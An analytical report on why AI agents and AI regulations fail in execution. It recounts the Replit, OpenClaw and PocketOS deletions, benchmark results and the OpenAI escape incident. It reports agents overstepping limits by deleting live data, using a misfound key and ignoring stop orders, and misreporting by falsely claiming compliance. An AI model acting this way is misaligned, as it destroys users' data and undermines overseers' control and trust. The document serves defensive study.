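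The request can also disappear when the agent's context fills up. The software then usually has a model summarise the context and carries on from the summary, a process called compaction. If the summary leaves out a rule, that rule no longer affects what the agent does. Even if the summary keeps it, later text may outweigh it, such as an urgent e-mail or an instruction to finish the job. And if the agent hands part of the work to a sub-agent with its own context, the sub-agent receives only the rules that the first agent passes on.

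### Three deletions

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with an agent from Replit. He had declared a freeze on changes, according to SFist (2025), but the agent deleted his live database. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) reports that he had told it not to change code without permission. In screenshots he posted, the agent wrote that it had ignored an instruction to show him all proposed changes first.

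That admission is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a model asked about its past actions can produce a plausible account from whatever text is in its context. The agent also told Lemkin that the deletion could not be undone, but The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that covered database changes.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta, lost e-mails to OpenClaw, an agent running on her Mac mini. According to her posts, reproduced in Willison (2026), she had told it to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to". Fortune (2026) reports that this had worked for weeks in a test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and by her account the agent lost the instruction in the process. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01 pm and told the agent to stop at 6:02 and 6:03, but it kept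 issuing commands. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, and it replied that it did and had violated it, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. Her question had just repeated the instruction, so the answer does not show that the agent had retained it until then. Another possible cause is a leftover instruction to "be proactive". Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had removed every such instruction she could find, but might have missed one.

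The third deletion happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane, describes a coding agent in the tool Cursor, running the model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in a test environment when it hit a login credential mismatch, and it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. It found an access key in an unrelated file. Crane had created the key to manage web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account. The agent used it to send a single request, which deleted the production database in nine seconds.

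The agent afterwards quoted a rule against destructive "git commands" and said it had broken that rule. Git is a program for tracking versions of code, but the deletion was a request to a hosting company, so the rule, read literally, did not cover it. Crane says the project also had its own safety rules.

| | Lost message | Misread or outweighed message | Late stop | Excess permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
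| Replit | No evidence | Probably | No, Lemkin found out afterwards | Yes, the agent could delete live data during a freeze |
| Yue's inbox | Yes, by Yue's account | Possibly | Yes | Yes, it could delete without approval |
| PocketOS | No evidence | Possibly, since the quoted rule named only git | No, there was no time for one | Yes, a key for domains could delete databases |

Yue's case fits inadequate execution best. Her instruction was appropriate and, if followed, would have saved the e-mails. Her orders to stop would also have saved them if they had taken effect at once. Lemkin's freeze fits too. At PocketOS, leaving a powerful key where the agent could read it was a wrong control action, and the quoted rule may have been too narrow, which would make it one too.

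Excess permission appears in all three rows, partly because an agent that loses an instruction but cannot delete anything does no damage, so the case goes unreported. Still, removing the permission would have prevented each loss, and nobody would have needed to establish why the model acted as it did.

### How many actions before somebody intervenes

The figure of 180 actions during OpenAI's 30-minute review delay is based on an assumed pace of one action every 10 seconds. Both the delay and the pace can vary widely.

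| Time until somebody stops the agent | One action a minute | One every 10 seconds | One every 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 1 at most | 3 | 15 |
| 5 minutes | 5 | 30 | 150 |
| 30 minutes | 30 | 180 | 900 |

Ten agents working in parallel multiply every figure by ten. If each action independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing irreversible damage, the chance of such damage is 0.3 per cent after 3 actions, 16 per cent after 180 (1 − 0.999¹⁸⁰) and 59 per cent after 900.

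Independence is a generous assumption, because an agent with a mistaken goal keeps pursuing it. A comment in one of the commands on Yue's screen read "Keep looping until we clear everything old". The number of actions is also a poor measure of damage when a single command can empty a folder. At PocketOS a single request did the damage, and no reviewer could have detected it, decided what to do and intervened within nine seconds. Faster monitoring helps against a run of small harmful steps, but one large step requires protection set up beforehand or a delay before the harm occurs.

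### What compaction does to rules

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated Yue's situation with the model gpt-oss-120b. The agent had to review an inbox and suggest deletions without carrying them out. After compaction at 100,000 tokens (word fragments), the experimenters sent a short message such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletion. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted e-mails without approval in 30 of them.

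The before-and-after comparison is not quite fair, because the instruction to continue came only after compaction. Comparing the 100 summaries with each other is fairer, and shows that losing the rule made a deletion far more likely. Of the 25 sessions whose summaries kept the rule, two (8 per cent) ended in a deletion, compared with 28 of the 75 (37 per cent) whose summaries omitted it.

In their wider tests, Wang and colleagues found that compaction methods kept on average only 17 per cent of the users' rules. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) found that 81 per cent of constraints survived in 44 real coding sessions. The two figures are not directly comparable because Wang and colleagues mostly tested smaller open models and planted rules in long, unrelated conversations, while Salle and colleagues also counted descriptions of what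 the user wanted built. The summaries lost only 6 per cent of those descriptions, compared with 36 per cent of instructions about how to work and 37 per cent of instructions about what to leave alone.

Salle and colleagues suggest that summaries omit prohibitions because the model writing the summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without them. The agent can often work out an omitted feature from the files it has written, but a prohibition may exist only in the conversation.

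They also gave agents a programming task with three rules against cheating and counted how many were missing from each summary:

| Model | Rules missing per summary, out of 3 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 |

Across the models, about one rule was missing after the first compaction and about two by the tenth, even though the prompt for the summaries explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. Each summary is based on the one before, so a lost rule does not come back. In these runs, though, cheating began before the first compaction, so the missing rules cannot explain why it started.

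The best-tested fix stores the rules separately from the summary. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message, copy any rule into a list, and attach the list to every summary. The list kept 90 to 95 per cent of the rules. On questions with two possible answers, compliance rose from about 54 per cent, hardly better than guessing, to between 93 and 96 per cent. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) infers more broadly that rules are lost through rewriting rather than shortening. Software can also shorten a context by deleting old tool results and leaving the user's words untouched. In one coding benchmark, agents using this method solved as many problems as agents using summaries.

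### Rules that the agent has read

Many failures involve a rule that is still in the agent's context. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 65 office tasks, each governed by a company handbook of 20 to 124 pages. A run passed only if the agent met every requirement and did nothing prohibited. The best model's pass rate was 21.9 per cent in June 2026, and the record had risen to 36.2 per cent by July.

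| Model (highest setting tested), July 2026 | Runs passed |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 23.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21.9% |
| Grok 4.5 | 15.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 11.2% |

Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from 21.9 to about 46 per cent when one missed requirement was allowed. A failed run is not necessarily dangerous, but the missed requirement was often a safety control, such as an approval. In one task, only two named people could authorise a dismissal, and a vice-president who was not one of them ordered one by e-mail. GPT-5.5 searched for the written authorisation, noted that there was none, and processed the dismissal anyway.

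*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it matters where a rule appears. In its 97 scenarios, an agent could achieve the user's goal only by breaking a rule. The user stated the rule in one version, and an internal document contained it in another. Some runs also included "persistence", meaning instructions to finish the task and reminders whenever the agent stopped.

| Average of 12 open models | Rule stated by the user | Rule in a document |
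|---|---|---|
| Without persistence | 4.7% broke it | 32.2% broke it |
| With persistence | 8.5% | 43.6% |

Individual models varied widely around these averages. When told to persist, GLM 5.3 broke 1.0 per cent of the rules in documents and gpt-oss-120b broke 89.7 per cent. The figures show that developers who tell an agent never to give up also weaken every rule that might require it to do so. Lee and colleagues did not test any closed models, so the figures do not show how the leading commercial agents behave.

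### Does restating the rule help?

In the inbox experiment, when the user repeated the rule in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13 in 100. That reduction makes the extra sentence worthwhile, but 13 in 100 is still a high failure rate for a safeguard.

It is much less clear that having the agent restate the rule helps. In a sample of 98 violations of document rules, Lee and colleagues found that the agent had written the rule down before breaking it in 87. A correct restatement therefore does not guarantee compliance. This does not prove that restating the rule is useless, because the sample contains only violations, and agents that obeyed may have written the rule down just as often. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) also distinguishes recalling a constraint from following it.

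A restatement is therefore useful in the same way as a pilot's readback. If a user asks for the current rules after compaction and one is missing, the user can supply it again. A correct answer shows that the rules are in the context, but the agent may still not follow them. The coast guard crew at Haneda read back their instruction correctly and still entered the runway.

An agent's report after the work is even worse evidence that it followed its instructions. In the runs that Lee and colleagues examined, each of the six models with the most violations disclosed them in at most 9 of about 20 cases. Panavas and colleagues found that nearly every failed run ended with a confident statement that the agent had followed the handbook. Whoever checks the work therefore has to look at the files, the mailbox or the database.

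### Stopping an agent

A stop command typed into the conversation is usually delivered like any other message. According to *Command queue*, in OpenClaw's current documentation, a message sent during a run by default reaches the model only after the tools already running have finished. If the run cannot accept new messages, the message waits until the run ends, which is too late to stop it. Once the message arrives, the model must also interpret it correctly. In *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), a test of six models on web tasks, agents often carried on with outdated assumptions after the user had changed or withdrawn part of a request.

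OpenClaw can also detect certain phrases before they reach the model and abort the run. OpenClaw (2026) added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to these phrases in a version numbered for the day after Yue's post. Her first and last orders that evening used those words, which suggests that the software had until then passed them to the model as ordinary conversation. The phrase must still be the whole message, so a remark like "stop checking the old folder" does not end the run. However, a frightened user may not think of a phrase on the list.

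A stop button avoids the problem of how to word a stop command. Replit's *Steer or queue follow-up messages* describes two ways to send a message to a working agent, and a separate Replit page describes a Stop control that interrupts the work. Such a control ends the program that runs the model, so it does not depend on the model following an instruction.

A stop command also has to stop all of the agent's work, including work that is still queued. OpenClaw's session-wide abort cancels waiting messages before it ends the active run, because otherwise the next message in the queue could start new work in a session that is only partly stopped. Commands already sent to another company's servers will still run. The user must also be able to reach the stop control. Yue could not use hers from her phone, and it may have been in another room.

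Developers can test directly whether an agent stops when told to. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) describes a simple test in which the tester gives the agent a harmless multi-step server check, sends a halt after its first or second command, and counts any further command as a failure. The same test would work for a stop button.

### Which remedies would have worked

| Remedy | Replit | Yue's inbox | PocketOS |
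|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions the agent cannot change | No write access to live data during the freeze | Access to read mail but not delete it | A key that can change only domains |
| Approval enforced by software | Lemkin sees the deletion first | Yue approves each batch | A person confirms the deletion |
| Reversible actions | Rollback | Trash folder | Delayed deletion |
| A stop outside the conversation | Too late | Limits the damage | Too late |

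Restricting an agent's permissions protects against the most causes, since it works whether the agent lost the rule, misread it or ignored it. But the restriction has to block the dangerous operation. Crane complained that Railway's keys could not be limited to one kind of operation. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replied for Railway that keys could be limited to a workspace, a project or an environment, but that the process for creating a key did not make this choice obvious. A key limited to the production project could presumably still have deleted the production database.

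A restriction is also of little use if the agent can lift it. Many tools in Lee and colleagues' scenarios had an emergency option with written conditions for its use. In the runs they examined, the most common kind of violation was using that option when the conditions did not apply. An override meant for people should require something that only a person has. Crane similarly proposes that approvals require a confirmation by text message or e-mail that the agent cannot complete itself.

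Approval takes time and attention. The trader at Citigroup dismissed hundreds of alerts without reading them, and a user who must approve every search and every opened file will soon do the same. Requiring approval only for irreversible steps keeps the requests few enough to read, provided that somebody has correctly identified those steps. The agent at PocketOS assumed that its deletion would affect only the test environment, so software that relied on the agent to flag dangerous steps would probably not have requested approval.

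Making actions reversible removes some of that burden. Railway's website already held deleted volumes for 48 hours, but its API deleted them immediately. After the incident, the company recovered PocketOS's data and extended the 48-hour delay to the API. Users now have two days to notice such a deletion, compared with the nine seconds Crane had. Yue's losses may also have been recoverable, since the commands on her screen moved mail to the trash. But a delay on deletion can't recall an e-mail that an agent has sent or a file it has published, so agents should either need approval for those actions or not have permission to take them.

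## Company commitments and laws on AI that were not carried out

Taking away an AI agent's permission to delete files works even if the agent has misunderstood its instructions. Lawmakers seldom have such direct control. Agencies, employers and product teams carry out a law on AI, and they decide what it requires of them before they act, so part of its intent can be lost at every level.

### New York's law on hiring software

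New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores, ranks or sorts candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, post the results and tell candidates about the tool. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) dates the start of these requirements to 5 July 2023. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 50 per cent of the men and 40 per cent of the women, the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8.

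In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues tested compliance by having 155 student investigators look for audits and notices from 391 employers. The students found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13, less than 5 per cent in each case, though a missing audit doesn't prove a breach.

| Why the investigators found no audit | Breach? |
|---|---|
| The employer uses no such software | No |
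| It uses software, but the score counts for too little to bring the tool under the law | No |
| It posted the audit where the investigators did not find it | Depends on where |
| It uses a covered tool and has no audit | Yes |

The second row comes from the city's rules for applying the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule people's conclusions. If a software score makes up 40 per cent of a candidate's mark and an interview the other 60, the employer needs no audit. If the interview instead makes up 35 per cent and a written test 25, the same score is the heaviest criterion and the employer needs an audit.

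Under New York City's law on automated hiring tools, the employer decides how much weight a tool's output gets and judges whether the law applies, and it need not tell anyone what it decided. Officers on the Herald of Free Enterprise reinterpreted an order about the bow doors in a way that the court later rejected, but New York's employers can often reinterpret their legal duty lawfully. Wright and colleagues called the result "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no published audit cannot tell whether the employer is obeying the law or evading it.

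The same discretion could affect which audits the public sees. Nearly all the audits that Wright and colleagues found reported impact ratios above 0.8, a common rule of thumb in American discrimination cases. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have decided that their tools fell outside the law. The published audits are not enough to distinguish these explanations. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules also let auditors decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

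When an employer uses a covered tool without an audit, that is inadequate execution, and better enforcement would help. Enforcement would not help with an employer that gives its software slightly less weight than its interviews, because that employer has done what the law requires. If candidates still need protection from that software, the law itself was too narrow.

### What the state's auditors found

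The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. The New York State Comptroller audited its enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints and reviewed employers' compliance, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Among 32 companies, the department had found one instance of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found 17 potential ones, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

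The word "potential" matters because the auditors could not always know how an employer used its software. Still, borderline cases alone cannot explain a gap of 17 to 1.

The department had particular trouble identifying breaches when employers did not disclose that they used AI or did not post an audit, according to the comptroller's summary, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reprinted. These employers most need checking, but complaints are unlikely to expose them because candidates who don't know that software rejected them won't know to complain.

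DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department committed to adopting most of the audit's recommendations. It is hard to tell whether enforcement has improved. In August 2026 the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still presented the December audit as the notable development under the law.

The city has a similar problem with its own software. In August 2026, City & State New York (2026) reported that a state audit had found the city relied on its agencies to report their own AI tools. A city spokesperson replied that the latest annual report listed a record number of tools. The increase could reflect more complete reporting or greater use of AI.

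### OpenAI's framework and GPT-5.3-Codex

A company may also have to follow safety rules that it wrote itself. Since January 2026 a California law, SB 53, has required large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards a model needs at each level of danger.

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as "High" for cybersecurity. At that level, OpenAI's safety framework calls for protection against outside misuse. If the company uses the model heavily in its own research, the framework also calls for safeguards against misalignment, meant to catch a model that deceives its developers, hides what it can do or sabotages their work. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without these misalignment safeguards, as Nolan (2026) reported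 in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

OpenAI replied that the framework required these safeguards only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. The company conceded that the wording was ambiguous. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

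The two sides largely agree about what was in place but disagree about whether the framework required more. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the release, that it had been monitoring internal use for five months, but only after the fact. It added that such monitoring did not prevent harm well enough for the risks of internal deployment.

OpenAI's reading makes some sense as policy, because a model that loses track of its task after an hour is less likely to copy itself out of the company or sabotage a research project unnoticed. The reading is weaker as an account of what the framework already required. In the system card that announced the release, OpenAI acknowledged that the framework's wording could give the impression that any internal deployment at the High level needed the safeguards, and explained what it had meant. If the wording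 was unclear, OpenAI should have corrected it before a model reached the threshold.

OpenAI also used two standards of proof. It treated the model as High for cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, but it treated the autonomy ability as absent because it had no evidence of it, while admitting that it lacked robust tests and relied on substitutes. The card did contain some evidence of greater autonomy. It said the model's performance in simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw the model produce new findings after tens of hours of work. Improved autonomy may still fall short of the dangerous kind, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judged that it did. But if OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cybersecurity, it would have needed the safeguards even on its own reading.

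This case counts as inadequate execution if the Midas Project is right that OpenAI did not carry out an appropriate commitment, but not if OpenAI is right that it had no such commitment. California has announced no finding on the complaint, and in February the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. Only that office can enforce SB 53 in court, since the law gives private parties no right to sue, according to National Law Review.

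In July 2026, agents running on later OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nolan reported in Fortune later that month that the Midas Project's founder argued these models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were now. The incident cannot settle the February dispute, because it involved different models. But it weakens any claim that the missing condition was far off, since OpenAI's models met it within about five months.

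The attack fell outside SB 53's rules on disclosure and enforcement, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In November the California Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI under state unfair competition and nuisance laws. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

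OpenAI's monitoring of its staff's use of models also had a gap. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported that a model trained for long-running tasks had failed in ways that tests before deployment had not caught. OpenAI paused access and added monitoring of the model's whole sequence of actions before restoring limited access.

### A European deadline that moved

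The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at a school. These duties were due to apply to stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026, but an amendment delayed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, National Law Review reports. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery, the date moved by a year, to 2 August 2028.

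The EU changed the order deliberately. It signed the amendment on 8 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and the amendment came into force on 27 July, six days before the first duties would have applied. A company that had done nothing by 2 August had therefore broken no rule. If the date had stood and companies had needed another 16 months to comply, the same gap in protection would have been a time lag in execution. Job candidates would notice no difference, but it is up to the legislature to close a gap created by an amendment, and up to companies and inspectors to close one caused by late compliance.

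A failure of execution at a higher level lay behind the change. The Act relies on technical standards to specify how companies can meet the duties, and on European Commission guidelines to specify which systems are high-risk. The standards were not ready, and the guidelines, which the Act had required by February 2026, were still in draft in July, as Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* records. In Leveson's terms, an input needed to carry out the duties was missing.

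The main case for postponement is that, without standards, each company has to guess what a regulator will accept, and may pay to build a compliance system and then pay again to replace it. Inspectors in different countries would also have to guess. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) says the amendment is meant to reduce the regulatory burden and address acknowledged implementation problems.

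However, the delay leaves people whom the systems assess without the Act's protection for longer. If an employer's software screens 10,000 applicants a month, it will screen 160,000 in 16 months. Some people may go without protection even after the new deadline, because the Act's duties generally apply to a system already on the market only if somebody later changes its design significantly. A hiring tool launched in the autumn of 2027 could therefore stay exempt for years. Companies that prepared on time also paid to do so while their competitors waited, and they may wait too next time.

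Imperfect compliance from August 2026 would have protected some people, and companies could have improved it once the standards arrived. The case for delay therefore depends on the cost of doing the work twice and the unfairness of uneven enforcement. For small firms with simple tools, these problems could well outweigh the benefit of complying early. They are a weaker reason to delay duties that need no technical standard, such as keeping records or telling people that a system is assessing them.

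The same problem could arise with the new dates. The Commission first proposed to link the start of the duties to the availability of standards, with a final deadline in case they never came. The amendment as passed sets fixed dates, which companies can plan around, but the duties will begin then even if the standards are unfinished. If the standards are not ready in time, the legislature will face the same choice again in 2027.

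### Names, records, audits and fines

Duties that belong to nobody are easy to neglect, and the simplest remedy is to name the person or body responsible. Shipping's safety code requires a named contact ashore for this reason, but several control actions in AI companies' published plans have nobody assigned to them. There is little evidence, though, that assigning a duty ensures it is carried out well. The department named to enforce New York's law lacked a reliable way to find breaches, and it found one where auditors found 17. OpenAI had an advisory group to review GPT-5.3-Codex, but the group lacked a clear rule and a good test of autonomy.

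Dated evidence of implementation would record which safeguard was running, on which systems, from what day, and how staff had checked it. OpenAI's system card came close to this for the company's internal monitoring, which let outsiders see that the monitoring fell short. No comparable check seems to have preceded the July attack. In a letter from several states, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) wrote that OpenAI had failed to confirm that its isolated test environment was actually isolated. A dated test might have exposed the weakness, but only if it involved the models about to run there, since an environment that contains one model may not contain a more capable one.

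In New York, the equivalent would be to require every large employer to file a yearly statement that either attaches an audit or explains why its software falls outside the law. Failing to file would then be a breach in itself, and inspectors could check the statements. Many employers with no such software would also have to file. Nobody has tried this under Local Law 144 or measured whether dated records make AI companies more likely to carry out their commitments, so the argument for both measures rests on how the known failures happened.

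Outside audit has the best evidence of the four remedies, at least for finding problems. The comptroller's auditors and the city's department reviewed the same 32 companies and got very different results. The evidence that audits also help correct problems is more limited. It comes from another New York body, the Equal Employment Practices Commission, which reviews city agencies' employment practices. In a follow-up audit, the New York City Comptroller found that the commission had carried out all three earlier recommendations, although it had disagreed with two of them. It had also reviewed 27 agencies that it had missed between 2013 and 2016. This evidence covers only one public body and three recommendations, and the commission might have made the changes anyway, although nobody outside would have known about them without the second audit.

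Fines depend on detection. An employer that considers only money will comply if

*p* · *F* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the agency catches a breach, *F* is the total fine and *C* is the cost of complying. Suppose an audit costs $20,000 and a year's fines would come to $100,000. If inspectors catch one breach in 17, the expected fine is about $5,900 and ignoring the law is cheaper. To reverse that, the city could raise the fine above $340,000 or catch more than one breach in five. Better detection is probably the more practical choice, because courts and legislatures resist very large fines for paperwork offences.

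SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the cost of developing a leading model. A company might worry more about a public finding that it broke its own safety framework, but there has been no such finding yet, so there is no evidence of how a company would respond. A company also cannot be fined for breaking a commitment if it has interpreted that commitment narrowly enough to have kept it.
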